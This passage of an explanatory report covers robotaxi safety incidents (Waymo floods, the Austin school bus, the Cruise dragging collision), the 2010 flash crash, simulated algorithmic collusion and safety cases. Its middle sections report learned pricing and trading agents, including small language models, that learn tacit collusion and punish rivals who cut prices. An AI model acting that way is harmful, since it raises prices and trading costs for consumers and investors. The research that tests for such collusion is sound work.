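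Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and the rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. During that time the rear car might accelerate at 3 m/s², and the front car might brake at 8 m/s² until it stops. The rear car would then cover 10.4 metres and reach 21.5 m/s before responding, and the front car would need 25 metres to stop.

| Braking the rear car can be relied on for | Its braking distance | Required gap |
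|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 57.8 m | 43.2 m |
| 6 m/s² | 38.5 m | 23.9 m |

Assuming that the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² rather than 6 m/s² lengthens the required gap by 19 metres, to 43 metres. An engineer who assumes 6 m/s² has to be sure that the car can brake that hard on a wet road with worn tyres. Assuming 4 m/s² is safer in that respect, but on a busy road other drivers will often move into the longer gap, and the car then has to slow down to restore it.

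*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that in a model of cars' motion, cars following the RSS rules for speed and distance along a lane never collide. It also derived monitors from the model to check whether simulated driving agrees with it.

The formula treats every reported speed and distance as correct. If the front car is travelling at 15 m/s but the perception system reports 20, the required gap at 4 m/s² is 54 metres, but the check will accept 43. If the system mistakes a stopped lorry for an overhead sign, the formula has no front car to apply to. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of these rules, cites attempts to allow for uncertain perception. A wider margin can cover an error of a few metres but not an object the system never detected.

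### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

Some limits of an operating domain are easy to check. For example, a car can compare its position with a map of approved roads. Weather limits are harder to check because a forecast covers a wide area, and cameras and lasers mostly detect the surface of floodwater, not its depth.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had needed rescuing from high water in the city on 4 April.

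The car had therefore at least partly recognised the hazard but responded badly. On faster roads, the software could slow for such water but not stop. Waymo recalled 3,791 driving systems, covering all its vehicles capable of driverless operation.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the operating domain on the day of the incident. It introduced weather-related controls and changed its maps to keep cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy.

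Restrictions like these work only if the warning comes before the flooding. On 20 May, heavy rain and blocked drains flooded parts of Atlanta, and another empty Waymo car got stuck. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service issued a flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

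AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes how a journalist riding in a different Waymo car that day got stuck three times. The car first pulled over into a flooded car park, and later drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, under a bridge, it took the right-hand lane, although the water was shallower in the left-hand lane and other cars were getting through there. Waymo didn't answer the newspaper's question about how its cars would respond to a burst water main. No weather alert would predict one, so the car itself needs a reliable response to water.

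Waymo suspended service in six US cities after storms, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Regulators can also narrow a controller's operating domain. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports one such restriction, from November 2026.

### The minimal risk condition

When a car can't continue safely, it should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the name is misleading, because a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash meets the definition even if the remaining risk is high.

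The best way to stop depends partly on what has failed. Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors (GM), ranked faults in five levels, according to investigation reports it filed with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

| Level | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor fault that creates no hazard | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
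| 3 | Fault that puts normal driving at risk | Pull over at the side of the road |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Use the backup system to slow gradually and steer away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

Stopping in the lane requires the least of a damaged system, but other traffic may hit the car, and the car may block an ambulance. Pulling over gets the car out of the way, but it requires moving again, and to do that safely the car's software has to detect what is around and underneath the car.

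### The Cruise collision of October 2023

Most of the public evidence on this collision comes from a law firm's report and a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Smith (2024), writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the law firm's clients included Cruise and GM. The published version of Exponent's analysis also has many passages removed.

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were side by side at a junction in San Francisco. After their light turned green, a woman started to cross the road on the far side of the junction, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. In the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming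 traffic blocked her path.

The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and its driver fled. Cruise's software had predicted the paths of both the woman and the Nissan, but it checked only whether either would get in the Cruise car's way, not whether they would hit each other. The impact threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed about 6.5 metres in front of the car, which hit her 0.78 seconds later at 18.6 mph. To avoid her, the car would have had to start braking the moment she landed, but the command to brake came about half a second later.

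Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the second collision either, since people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. Koopman considers this comparison too narrow. California law requires drivers to reduce speed for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, and the car had accelerated towards one. The car also had a view of the first collision, which many drivers would have taken as a reason to brake.

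The car ran over the woman and stopped 1.8 seconds after hitting her. About a twentieth of a second later it began to move again. Its collision detection system had wrongly inferred a side impact, which called for the car to pull over to the edge of the road instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error had mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software didn't accept the position as a suitable place to stop. Correcting either error would probably have kept the car still.

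The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a side camera throughout, but the software detected her legs only briefly and neither identified nor tracked them. Her body resisted the car's movement, which made one wheel turn differently from the others. The software treated this as a fault and stopped the car. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet. A basic check on wheel speeds prevented further harm after a much more complex perception system had failed, although the check acted late.

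Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the collision, but it was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that after any detected collision, a car should wait for remote staff to assess the scene before it moves, although it would block a lane for a short time.

Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that a Waymo car stopped in its lane almost immediately after hitting a child near a school in Santa Monica in early 2026. It stayed there until a remote worker, who had called the emergency services, directed it to the kerb. The child got up, walked to the side of the road and reported minor injuries. This collision was much simpler than the Cruise one, so it doesn't show how a Waymo car would have handled a person trapped underneath it.

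Cruise's conduct after the collision made the consequences worse for the company. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Staff met with NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles that day and played or tried to play the full video. They didn't mention the dragging aloud, and a poor internet connection may have prevented officials from seeing it. The law firm found no proof that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, but it did not interview the officials. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise then recalled 950 vehicles, and its chief executive resigned.

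### Asking a person for help

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless car. It differs from remote driving, in which the person steers and brakes. A car at 15 m/s travels 7.5 metres during a half-second connection delay, which is a good reason to leave moment-to-moment driving to the car. The distinction isn't always clear in practice. The stranded passenger in Atlanta said that remote agents twice had to reverse her car out of the water.

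A remote agent can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus from the opposite direction. The bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so state law required traffic to stop. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary finding by the US transport accident investigator.

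The Waymo car then asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB is investigating and has not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer. Waymo had already issued a software recall over school buses in December 2025, but better software doesn't necessarily protect against a wrong answer from an agent.

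A very low error rate can still produce many mistakes in a large fleet. Waymo says it provides over half a million trips a week, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). If one trip in 100 led to a question and agents answered 1 percent of the questions wrongly, they would give 50 wrong answers a week. Both rates are assumptions, since Waymo has not published a comparable error rate.

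Waymo could require the car to stay stopped while its own sensors indicate flashing lights, whatever the agent answers. But the agent could not then correct a false alarm, and correcting false alarms is one of the main reasons for asking an agent. Alternatively, a second agent could confirm any answer that would let the car pass a possible school bus. This would lengthen some stops, and it would help less if both agents saw the same unclear image.

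### Caution and blocked roads

Companies face criticism both for cars that take risks and for cars that block traffic. Before the October collision, Cruise's cars had blocked San Francisco streets and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged Cruise to design a car that would clear the lane as soon as possible, even after hitting something.

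The same choice arises in floods. In early May 2026, soon after the recall, a Waymo car blocked a lane in Austin because of water on the road. Witnesses said human drivers in the next lane got through easily (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*). In November, Waymo paused service in San Francisco after several of its cars caused traffic jams on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

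Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 patches of standing water, ten of them deep enough to trap a car. If the cars stop at every patch, they avoid all ten but block the road needlessly 990 times. If they use a detector that recognises nine of the ten deep patches and mistakes 5 percent of the shallow ones for deep, they make about 50 needless stops and one car gets trapped. Relying on the detector may be reasonable on a quiet street where the water is still, but it would be much harder to defend beside a fast-flowing creek, where a trapped car could be swept away with a passenger inside.

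The car may also have better options than stopping or carrying on, such as turning round before it reaches the water. An attentive person in the driver's seat, as in Tesla's supervised system, can often choose between these options immediately. A driverless car's choice depends on how far ahead it detects the problem and whether it has room to turn. Once a car has hit someone, the case for staying still is much stronger, because blocking a lane does far less harm than moving the car with a person underneath. A company can avoid much of the flooding problem by suspending rides before a storm, though it will sometimes cancel them for a flood that never comes.

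## When many controllers share a market or a road

A controller can pass its tests and still cause harm when it operates alongside others, because those tests mostly examine one controller at a time. The evidence comes from simulations and two real events, a market crash in 2010 and a power cut in San Francisco in 2025. The crash involved hand-written code, and nearly everything known about collusion between learned traders comes from simulated markets.

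### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. Worry about Greek debt had already made markets volatile, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of E-Mini contracts (75,000 of them), which are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the main official account, written by staff of the US futures and securities regulators, does not name the seller. Mother Jones (2010) identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas.

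The program aimed to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This rule assumes that high volume means many willing buyers, in which case a seller with a small share of the trading shouldn't move the price much. But high-frequency traders bought the early contracts and then resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second stretch, according to the CFTC and SEC, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Every resale counted as volume, so the program sent more sell orders (CNNMoney, 2010).

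A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose other trading amounts to 20,000 contracts a minute, and every contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute as firms pass it around. Volume then settles at

20,000 / (1 − 0.09 × k)

If k is 5, volume settles at about 36,400 contracts and the program sells 3,270 a minute, compared with 1,800 if it responded only to the other trading. If k reaches 11.1, the formula has no solution and volume keeps growing until something else stops it. The number of investors willing to hold the contracts is the same in all cases.

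By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. In the 13 minutes to 2:45, investors who were reducing their positions, not just trading in and out, sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those increasing their positions bought only about 50,000. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise, but the program kept selling until 2:51. By then the disruption had spread to individual shares, where it mostly ended by 3 p.m.

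People still disagree about how much the program mattered. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) said there was no single culprit. He pointed to the nervous market and to traders who carried the shock from one venue to another. The economist Pete Kyle gives the program a larger role in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He argues that the 9 percent rule sped up the sale as contracts changed hands faster, which probably increased the sale's effect on the price. He adds that high-frequency traders softened the fall at first, then worsened it by selling what they had bought.

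The data firm Nanex dated the start of the crash to 2:42:44, when it believed one or more fast market makers had reached their position limits and sold. That account comes second-hand from NexusFi, a traders' website, so it deserves less weight than the official report. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with spoofing the E-Mini market and said he had contributed to the crash.

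These accounts are partly compatible. A market with few buyers may have been vulnerable to several shocks, and a position limit that protects one market maker forces it to sell when others need it to buy. The selling program was hand-written, but a learned controller that treats recent volume as a sign of liquidity could enter the same feedback loop, especially if it trained on recordings in which its own sales never changed the volume.

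### Controllers that trade alike

Controllers can also move a market together without reacting to one another. Firms that train similar networks on the same price history may produce controllers that sell on the same signal. Suppose 100 controllers each buy or sell 1,000 shares in a given minute, with equal probability. If their choices are independent, the net order is typically about 10,000 shares. If the correlation between any two controllers is 0.25, the net order is typically about 51,000 shares, and if they all choose alike, it is 100,000. Testing one controller alone would not reveal the difference, because each controller is equally likely to buy or sell in all three cases.

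*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Market Making* (Wang, Ventre and Polukarov, 2025) gives a small example of how identical policies behave in a shared simulated market. The bids of two copies of one market-making policy differed by an average of 0.012, compared with 0.189 for two policies trained differently. Both copies lost money in the same step 12 percent of the time, and the different pair did so 10 percent of the time, a gap small enough to be chance. Prices in this market moved at random whatever the market makers did, so their trading couldn't cause a crash.

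### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Tacit collusion means holding prices or profits above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. In the standard experiment, from 2020, by Emilio Calvano and three other economists, two simulated firms repeatedly set prices for similar products. Each firm uses Q-learning and keeps a table of estimates, as in Nevmyvaka and colleagues' execution study, but here the estimates are of long-run profit. Each firm has 15 possible prices, so there are 225 combinations of the two firms' last prices. The table has an entry for each price the firm could set next after each combination, which makes 225 × 15, or 3,375, entries. The firms usually pick the price with the highest estimate but sometimes pick one at random, and they do so less often as training goes on.

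The researchers measured the result with the profit gain:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit is profit at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, where neither firm can do better by changing only its own price. Monopoly profit is the highest average profit per firm if the firms set prices jointly. If each firm would earn 100 under competition and 150 under monopoly, but earns 135 with the algorithms, the profit gain is (135 − 100) / (150 − 100) = 0.7.

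A high profit gain alone doesn't prove collusion, since a firm might charge too much because it has learned badly. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one algorithm to cut its price. The other responded with its own cut, which made the first unprofitable, and both then gradually returned to high prices, though neither had been instructed to do this.

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, made this kind of test more precise. They copy a running market, force one controller in the copy to deviate, and keep all the random draws the same in both, so any later difference is due to the deviation. They reran the pricing experiment and found a profit gain of 0.86. The rival cut its price by 1.3 times as much as the deviating controller had. A rival that only maximised its profit in each round would have cut its price by 0.29 to 0.44 times as much, so the rest of the response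 looks like punishment.

They also trained small language models to set prices by reinforcement learning. A model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high but never punished a cut. One trained against a cheating rival learned to match cuts. Both models earned about 96 percent of the possible profit gain when paired with copies of themselves. Only the model trained against a cheater could defend that gain, and it did so in only four of nine training runs. A regulator who looked only at prices or profits could not tell these two cases apart.

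### Informed traders who hold back

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied the question in financial markets. Their simulated traders have some information about an asset's value and trade on it, while other people trade for unrelated reasons, and economists call this unrelated trading noise. A market maker sees only the total orders and uses that total to set the price. Each informed trader wants to buy a lot when the asset is cheap, but large orders push the price up for all of them.

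The table shows the incentives for two informed traders in Tran and Yu's version of this market, where the price response is fixed. Profits are relative to the competitive level, and the last row follows from the same formulas.

| Behaviour | A's order | B's order | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 71 | 71 | 100 | 100 |
| Both hold back | 53 | 53 | 112.5 | 112.5 |
| A cheats, B holds back | 80 | 53 | 127 | 84 |

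Two informed traders both profit more if they hold back, but either can profit even more by trading aggressively while the other holds back, so restraint should collapse unless something prevents it. When informed traders hold back, prices also reflect less of what they know, which makes prices less useful to everyone else.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji, whose work Aldridge summarises, found two ways in which Q-learning traders came to trade less heavily. In one, traders punish each other for trading too heavily. If the price moves more than expected, a trader treats this as a sign that another has traded too heavily, and trades heavily in response. This requires a market with little noise and prices that are not very efficient, since otherwise a trader can't distinguish another's heavy trading from chance.

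The other relies on a shared learning error and can persist when noise is high. Suppose a large order earns 10 on average and a small one earns 8. Profit on the large order varies more because noise affects every share in it. After a few unlucky draws, the controller's estimate for the large order may fall to 6. It then stops placing large orders, so the estimate is never corrected. An estimate that is too high does get corrected, because the controller keeps placing that order and the lower profits bring the estimate down. Controllers that learn this way therefore all drift towards small orders, even though none of them is responding to the others.

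Tran and Yu's results support the learning-error explanation more than the punishment one. In their rerun of the trading market, Q-learning traders closed 86 percent of the gap between competitive and cartel trading, yet when one cheated, the other did not respond, and the cheating was profitable. Traders programmed to value only the current round, which later punishment could not deter, traded even less. The effect disappeared when the learning method also updated its estimates for orders the trader had not placed. With very little noise, the rival did respond to cheating, but too weakly to make it unprofitable.

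An even simpler habit can produce the same appearance. Some small language models, trained against copies of themselves, learned to order exactly the number given as the asset's value. For two such traders, a measure that runs from 0 for competitive trading to 1 for a cartel equals

4 × (1 − 1.41 / s)

where s is the volume of noise trading relative to the variation in the asset's value. At s = 1.41 the traders look perfectly competitive, and at s = 2 they score 1.17, which is beyond a full cartel. The rule is the same in both markets. In the test at s = 2, the traders earned about 15 percent more than the competitive profit, and each would have placed the same orders with no rival present.

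### Selling and market making

Execution controllers can also raise one another's costs. If two funds are selling the same share, each has a reason to sell early, before the other pushes the price down, although both would do better by selling at an even pace. Koulouris and Campajola trained pairs of sellers, varying what the controllers could observe. Those that could observe only the current price, their remaining stock and the time stayed close to competitive selling, even after a redesign gave the price more influence. Those that also received the history of prices and of their own trades during the sale sold more slowly, and in many runs both had lower costs than under competition. Extending training from 10,000 to 60,000 simulated sales neither returned them to competitive selling nor brought them all the way to an even pace.

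In their follow-up, Koulouris and Campajola tested whether punishment was responsible. They trained ten pairs of controllers with access to this history, then forced one seller in each pair to make an unusually large first sale. The other seller responded by selling faster over the next few steps, lowering the price while the cheater still had stock to sell. The cheater lost more from this than it had gained, in all ten pairs and all 10,000 test cases. Punishing cost the other seller almost nothing on average.

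A seller that seems to punish a cheater by selling faster might only be making the best response to a price that has already fallen. To check this, the researchers sampled thousands of similar selling plans and found some that would have earned the seller more and hurt the cheater less. That counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out, since an imperfectly trained controller may miss the best plan for other reasons.

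Each seller had 100 units to sell at a starting price of 10, and in most steps the punisher changed its sales by only about a tenth of a unit or less. Such a change would be invisible in an ordinary market, where random price moves are far larger than in this one. The possible saving was also small, since with these settings selling at an even pace costs each seller 13.0 in total, compared with about 13.7 under an earlier formula for competitive selling. Slower selling by two funds also isn't clearly bad for the market, though their buyers pay slightly more.

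By contrast, Wang, Ventre and Polukarov found no sign of collusion among market makers. They trained one policy alone and then trained others against it, including one trained only to reduce the first one's profit. That last policy took 84 percent of the trades and narrowed the average spread from 4.96 to 4.01.

But their design gave collusion little chance to develop. The policy trained first stayed fixed while its rivals learned, so the two sides could not learn to reward and punish each other. No market maker observed the others' quotes, and the researchers did not force any of them to deviate to see what would happen. When two copies of the same profit-seeking policy competed, the average spread was 4.24, no narrower than the 4.19 that one copy charged as the only market maker. Wang and colleagues suggest that collusion may have been absent because the price followed a random process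 that the market makers could not influence.

*The Invisible Handshake* (Foscari, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) proves that a learning market maker and a learning trader can push prices further and further above their underlying value without communicating. Each tries to increase the total value of its cash and shares at the current price, a common objective in trading. If both hold shares, a purchase that raises the price makes both richer on paper, though the gains might vanish if everyone tried to sell. The model has no trader who notices that the price is too high and bets against it, so the result is stronger evidence that the incentive is bad than that a bubble would form.

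### How much of this would survive in a real market

A common objection is that algorithms take too long to learn to collude. Calvano's algorithms needed about a million rounds, which is more than a century if firms change prices once an hour. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) cut this to about 50,000 rounds, or six years, with a newer learning method that uses neural networks. In 36 percent of his tests, punishment made a one-round price cut unprofitable.

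Trading is much faster than this. At one decision a second, 50,000 rounds take just over two days of US market hours, and a million take about 43 days. A market seldom stays the same for that long, but firms also train their controllers before using them, so much of the learning could happen in a simulator. The learning time alone is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the risk.

The number of traders is a better objection. Most of the experiments have two. In the informed-trading market above, if n traders share a cartel's profit equally, one that cheats for a single round multiplies its profit by

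(n + 1)² / (4n)

That is a gain of 12.5 percent with two traders, 80 percent with five and just over 200 percent with ten. With more traders, each one's order is also a smaller part of the total, so cheating would be harder to detect. But the shared learning error doesn't depend on detecting cheating, so adding traders may do less to prevent it.

Most experiments also use identical algorithms, often with identical costs, but firms wouldn't all choose the same algorithm. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) studied firms that each choose a trained policy and a way of updating it, then meet rivals that may have chosen differently. When costs were equal, every type of algorithm they tested had at least one stable combination of choices that led to collusion. Shorter contests weakened collusion among Q-learning firms, and unequal costs substantially reduced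 it. Two Q-learning policies trained separately could earn less than competitive profits when they met without further learning. So collusion doesn't require firms to coordinate their choice of algorithm, but it is more fragile than the early experiments suggested.

The best-known evidence outside simulations comes from German petrol stations. In a 2023 study that Frick describes, Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors both adopted pricing algorithms, but did not change significantly when only one did. The rise took a couple of years. Petrol stations are a favourable setting for collusion because each has a few known neighbours and can read their prices at any time, whereas orders on an exchange are mostly anonymous and come from many firms.

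No public study appears to have shown learned controllers colluding on a real securities market. This is weak evidence that they don't collude, because firms keep their orders and algorithms private, and wide spreads or light trading can have many causes. The most informative test is to force one controller to deviate from its usual strategy in a copy of the market, which requires access to the controllers. A firm could run this test on its own controllers in simulation before release, and a regulator could ask for the results.

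### Fleets that stop together

Cars from one operator run the same software, so they tend to make the same mistake in the same conditions. Suppose each of 1,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in traffic in any hour. If the stops are independent, about one car stops each hour, and the chance of ten or more stopping in the same hour is about one in nine million. If a shared fault instead stops all 1,000 cars once every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, the average is still one car an hour, but the whole fleet blocks the streets at once.

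On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions across the city, some of them blocking traffic, and the company suspended its service that evening. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. It said the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that some waited a long time for an answer.

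Requesting confirmation was a sensible precaution for a single car at a broken light, but it failed because every car relied on the same group of people. As an invented example, suppose 40 remote staff each take 30 seconds per question, so they can answer 4,800 an hour. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour, almost none has to wait. If a power cut raises this to ten questions for every hour a car spends moving, the staff can keep only 480 cars moving. The other 520 are stationary at any moment, for an average of six and a half minutes per question. The tenfold rise in questions stops about half the fleet, even though each car is as capable as before.

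Waymo later said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars would send far fewer questions to people, but this also removes a human check when other drivers are confused too. The 7,000 successful crossings don't show whether crossing without that check is safe, because some of them included it.

Like power cuts, bad weather and map errors can affect many cars at once. Heavy rain led Waymo to suspend service in several cities in 2026, and a single map error can send several cars into the same road closure. Such shared causes limit what a safety record can show. A million trips on ordinary evenings don't show how the cars would handle a citywide power cut, and a thousand cars caught in one power cut provide much less evidence than a thousand separate emergencies would.

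### Diversity, pauses and market design

Diversity among controllers can reduce shared mistakes, but its effects are mixed. Market makers with different inventory limits won't all have to sell at the same moment, and Luo and colleagues' results suggest that differences between firms make collusion harder. Different designs may still share a weakness if they learned from the same data. Varying a controller's rivals during training can also make collusion worse, since Tran and Yu's pricing models learned to enforce high prices by training against a rival that cheated. For a robotaxi operator, running several independent driving systems would multiply the cost of testing, and each system would have driven fewer miles. A separate, simpler way of clearing a junction is more realistic, provided that it doesn't depend on the same maps, network connection or staff as the main system.

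Pausing trading worked well in the flash crash, when five seconds was enough for buyers to return. But a pause does nothing about collusion, which may look like a calm market. Stopping every car in a fleet where it stands would recreate the San Francisco problem, so an operator needs to stop accepting new rides and bring cars off the road gradually, while enough staff are free to help.

Staged updates limit the damage from a new fault. If an operator with 3,000 cars sends new software to only 150 of them for the first week, a fault can affect at most 5 percent of the fleet that week. Staging protects only against faults that appear during that week. The problem with the confirmation requests would have gone unnoticed in almost any staged release, because a few cars sending them in normal conditions would never have overloaded the staff. Operators can find that kind of problem by simulating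 the whole service, including the remote staff and the mobile network, when every car needs help at once.

Changing a market's rules can remove some causes of harm. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval and trades them all at one price, so arriving a few microseconds earlier brings no advantage. Contracts also couldn't change hands several times within one interval, which might have weakened the feedback in 2010. But no new price can form between auctions. Aldridge reports that when Taiwan's stock exchange replaced batch auctions with continuous trading in 2020, liquidity and price efficiency improved significantly for small and medium-sized companies. Batch auctions are also unlikely to prevent collusion, since traders would still meet repeatedly and learn from each published price.

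Developers can act on collusion more directly through training, as the fix for the shared learning error shows. For collusion enforced by punishment, Koulouris and Campajola describe a 2026 method by Karthik Sivachandran and Rohan Paleja that penalises a controller for changing its behaviour in response to past actions and adds invented examples in which cheating goes unpunished. The method reduced collusion in simulated contests over prices and quantities. Withholding the price history might work for sellers, but execution controllers use recent orders and prices to recognise a falling market, so withholding them would raise trading costs for the fund's investors. The firm bearing that cost may also profit from the collusion, so regulators probably can't rely on firms to adopt this protection voluntarily.

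## Approving release: safety cases and the rules in force

Someone has to judge whether the test results and other evidence together show that a controller is ready. That may be a manager at the company, an outside assessor or a government official. Developers of self-driving cars increasingly set out their reasoning in a safety case, and several governments require one or plan to. Trading firms mostly follow rules about limits, testing and sign-off. The evidence in this section comes mainly from legal texts, standards and law-firm summaries, which show what companies have to do but not how well it works.

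### A safety case for one claim

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Its claims are statements that are either true or false, its evidence includes items such as test results, and its argument explains why the evidence supports the claims.

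Suppose a robotaxi company wants to claim that its car yields to pedestrians at night. Nobody can test that wording, because it has no conditions and no failure rate. A testable version would be that on mapped streets with speed limits of up to 35 mph, at night and without fog or heavy rain, the car fails to yield to a pedestrian with the right of way at most once in 100,000 encounters. (This example and its numbers are invented.)

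The company might argue that the car can fail in only three ways: it detects the pedestrian too late, plans a path that doesn't yield, or fails to carry out a good path. A limit of one failure in 100,000 allows ten in a million, which the company can divide among the three. About 3/F trials without a failure support a failure rate below F with 95 percent confidence, according to Kalra and Paddock's formula.

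| Sub-claim | Failures allowed per million | Evidence, with no failures | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car detects the pedestrian at least 28 metres away | 5 | 600,000 recorded night encounters | The recordings match the people and streets the car will meet |
| It plans a path that yields | 3 | 1 million closed-loop simulated encounters | Simulated pedestrians behave like real ones |
| It brakes and steers as planned | 2 | 1.5 million stops by existing cars | Brakes, tyres and roads stay as good as in those stops |

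A car at 35 mph needs 28 metres to stop, covering about 8 metres during a half-second response and 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². The company also needs evidence that the car recognises fog and heavy rain and ends its trips safely, since none of the evidence in the table applies in those conditions.

The three limits add up to ten per million whether or not the failures are related, but the company can claim only 85 percent confidence in that total. Each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15 percent. To claim 95 percent confidence, the company would need about 37 percent more failure-free trials for each sub-claim.

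A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. For example, the network under test may also have labelled the recordings, so pedestrians it missed never entered the test. Or the company may have overlooked light rain, which the claim allows. If the car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road, it needs 38 metres to stop, but the evidence covers detection at 28 metres. The company could fix this by limiting the car to 25 mph in rain, which cuts the stopping distance to about 21 metres.

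The argument may also be incomplete. Its list of three failures leaves out the possibility that a remote agent wrongly tells a waiting car to proceed, as happened beside the school bus in Austin. Results from the road can also defeat the top-level claim directly. If the true failure rate were one in 100,000, the chance of two or more failures in the first 10,000 encounters would be about 0.5 percent, so two failures would be a strong reason to withdraw the claim.

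Nguyen (2026), in *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, suggests another possible defeater, for cars that use a vision-language model to interpret dark scenes. The benchmark's 20,151 questions include matched pairs that keep the same fact about a scene but change whether the images show enough to support an answer. When they don't, the model should decline. The best model without special training got 67 percent of the well-supported questions right. But it correctly answered or declined and also located everything that mattered in the scene on only 22 percent of the matched questions. The benchmark tests question answering, not driving, so it doesn't show that any car fails to yield, but it gives an assessor good reason to ask for the same kind of test on the car's own model.

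### What the standards require

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, was first published in 2020 and requires a safety case for the whole system. Philip Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise collision appears earlier, led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and topics that the company must address or justify leaving out, and it requires an independent assessment. It also requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements made in service that would show if a claim had stopped being true, such as the count of failures to yield in the example.

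ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken. One example is the Waymo car that drove into floodwater in San Antonio. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, engineers sort scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, then try to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups.

ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, extends both standards to AI components in road vehicles. Engineers have to derive safety requirements for the learned part, manage its data as carefully as they would any other component, analyse its errors and keep checking it after release. For the pedestrian claim, they would have to specify and justify how many night encounters with children and wheelchair users the data should contain.

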